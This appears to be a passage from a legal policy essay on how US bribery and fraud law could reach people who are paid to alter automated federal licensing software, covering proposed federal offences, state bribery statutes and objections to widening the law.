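Advance opinions from the Justice Department could help honest companies. In November 2019 an investment adviser asked the department about a $237,500 fee it planned to pay in connection with a purchase from an affiliate of a foreign state-owned bank. The department replied nine months later that it saw no foreign-bribery violation. Under a similar procedure, a software vendor could ask whether it may sell faster technical support to licence applicants, although an operator who wants to sell overrides is unlikely to ask.

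### Treating the software's decision as the Administrator's

Congress could pass a law under which a decision that software issues under an official's authority counts as that official's decision. Some benefit laws already come close, such as the requirement that veterans' decision letters summarise evidence "considered by the Secretary". The proposed law would make the software's refusal of the applicant with 62 a decision of the Administrator, and so probably an official act.

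This proposal would not make an innocent Administrator guilty of bribery, because the Administrator accepted nothing and did not know about the bribe. It would also have the same problem as attribution by the courts. The applicant would be easier to convict, but the operator who took the money could still argue that the act was the Administrator's.

The rule would have a similar effect on gratuities, because section 201(c) requires an official act by the official who receives the gift. An applicant who sent the Administrator a $500 watch after an automated grant might be rewarding the Administrator's own act, even if the Administrator had never heard of the application. The same watch sent to an operator who had corrected the score might not count as a reward for the operator's own act, because the law would attribute the grant to someone else.

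Congress would do better to focus on the person who changes the result. It could define an official act to include causing an automated system to grant, refuse or rank an application differently. The operator would then perform the act, and nobody would have to pretend that the Administrator had decided the case. Congress could also treat an offer typed into the chat interface as an offer to the Administrator, much as British law treats a lie to a machine as a representation. That would punish applicants for trying to bribe someone they may never have meant to reach.

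### An offence for anyone who can alter the system

Even that definition would not cover an engineer who is not a public official, such as one who works on a standard scoring package. Congress could close this gap by making it a crime to corruptly pay anyone, regardless of employer, to alter a system that a federal agency uses to make decisions, or to accept such a payment.

The nearest model is commercial bribery, an offence under state law. *State Tools to Address Federal Corruption* (Godar, 2025), a survey published by the University of Wisconsin, describes the offence as typically covering payments to an employee or agent to influence how they conduct their employer's business, without the employer's knowledge or consent. Neither the payer nor the recipient has to be a public official.

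A federal offence that copied the consent rule would not cover a bribe if the vendor's owners approved it and kept the money, because the employer would have consented even though the agency knew nothing. The offence should therefore depend on whether the agency authorised the change.

Any change to the law should also not criminalize ordinary software business. Suppose a bank pays the vendor to give more weight to steady employment, and the next update carries that change into the licensing system. The bank's payment has altered federal decisions, but the bank meant only to improve its own software. Requiring intent to change government decisions would protect the bank, as well as an engineer who did not know that any agency used the product.

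The law would also have to define altering a system. The definition could cover changes to code, settings, training data or records. It could also cover interference with which cases reach the software, which would address bribes like those suspected at the port in Madagascar. With these limits, the offence would cover the paid override, the lower passing score and the engineer's altered weights, without requiring an official act. It would not cover an offer made only to the software, or an applicant who pays nobody.

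Congress would need to change fraud law to deal more fully with applicants who pay nobody. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers describes a bill that would have extended mail and wire fraud to "money, property, or anything of value", a phrase the association understood to include licences and permits. The bill would have largely reversed *Cleveland* for applicants who lie, but it probably would not have affected those who only state true facts in words that the software overrates.

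### State bribery laws

State prosecutors may be able to act without new federal law. Every state punishes bribery, but Godar found that only Colorado, Indiana and Maine expressly define public servants to include federal officials. By December 2025, the Justice Department section that prosecutes public corruption had shrunk from 36 lawyers to two, and the FBI had disbanded its public corruption team.

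Colorado's bribery law covers payments meant to influence a public servant's judgment, discretion "or other action in his official capacity". It would probably cover a federal operator in Denver who sold an override, since those words do not require a pending matter. Colorado separately punishes a public servant who knowingly commits an unauthorised act to benefit someone, so it might reach an operator who raised a friend's score for free, which is not bribery. Maine punishes some rewards for past official action, so its law could cover certain thank-you payments.

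Most states would have to rely on other laws when the corrupt employee works for the federal government. Commercial bribery laws could cover a vendor engineer, but they vary. New York courts have applied the state's law to schemes to corrupt foreign officials, while some states limit the offence to private employees or require proof of economic loss. Whether the engineer committed a crime could therefore depend on where the payment and the work took place. A defendant might also claim immunity as a federal official or try to move the case to federal court, although Godar thinks immunity is unlikely to protect corrupt conduct.

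State law is a more natural remedy when the software belongs to a state agency. MultiState, a firm that advises lobbyists on compliance, argues that *McDonnell* and *Snyder* have left more corruption cases to state and local prosecutors. Godar's survey covers corruption in general, so its application to software is an inference from the wording of state laws.

### Whether Congress should widen the offence

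Critics worry that a broad bribery law would punish ordinary politics. In an example from Albert Alschuler that Mance and Mistree discuss, Aristotle is governor of New Jersey. Even if he acted only for the public good, some of his decisions would benefit his supporters, and a prosecutor might call their support a bribe. Murphy (2017) considers the line drawn in *McDonnell* reasonable but accepts that it may protect some conduct that seems corrupt.

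Mance and Mistree reply that guidance from the Attorney General could reassure honest officials. This does not fully answer Chief Justice Roberts, who refused to rely on the government to use a broad criminal law responsibly. An attorney general could also change the guidance, perhaps after an election.

The concern about ordinary contact is much weaker for software settings. An applicant may properly ask an operator to correct an error, and a trade association may ask the Administrator to lower the passing score. Neither has a normal reason to pay an operator to change a score secretly. Operators also do not run for office or need campaign contributions. *Different Quids for Different Quos* (Wilson, 2019) argues that Congress should apply different standards to campaign contributions and gratuities. That distinction could protect political support without protecting cash paid to an agency's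 technical staff.

Fair notice is a more serious problem for the broad proposals. "Improper advantage" could cover many kinds of favour, and people may disagree about how far an employee's duty extends. An offence limited to paid, unauthorised changes to government decisions would give clearer warning, especially if agencies recorded who is allowed to change each setting.

Federalism is a smaller concern when the system belongs to a federal agency, but it still matters. In *McDonnell*, both sides used section 201's definition of "official act" for charges against a state governor. If Congress widens that definition, prosecutors may try to apply it to state officials as well. A separate offence for federal decision systems would reduce that risk.

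Opponents can also argue that official-duty bribery already covers most of these cases, and this is largely true of federal operators who break a rule for money. Yancopoulos argues that prosecutors still have "ample room" to pursue state and local corruption after *McDonnell*, but her evidence is not about federal operators.

The ban on bribing officials to violate their duties is less useful if the agency has no rule about who may change an automated system's passing score. The agency could write such a rule without waiting for Congress. But the rule would not make an engineer who works on a vendor's standard software package a public official, so Congress has more reason to create a new offence for vendors than to redefine official acts for federal employees.
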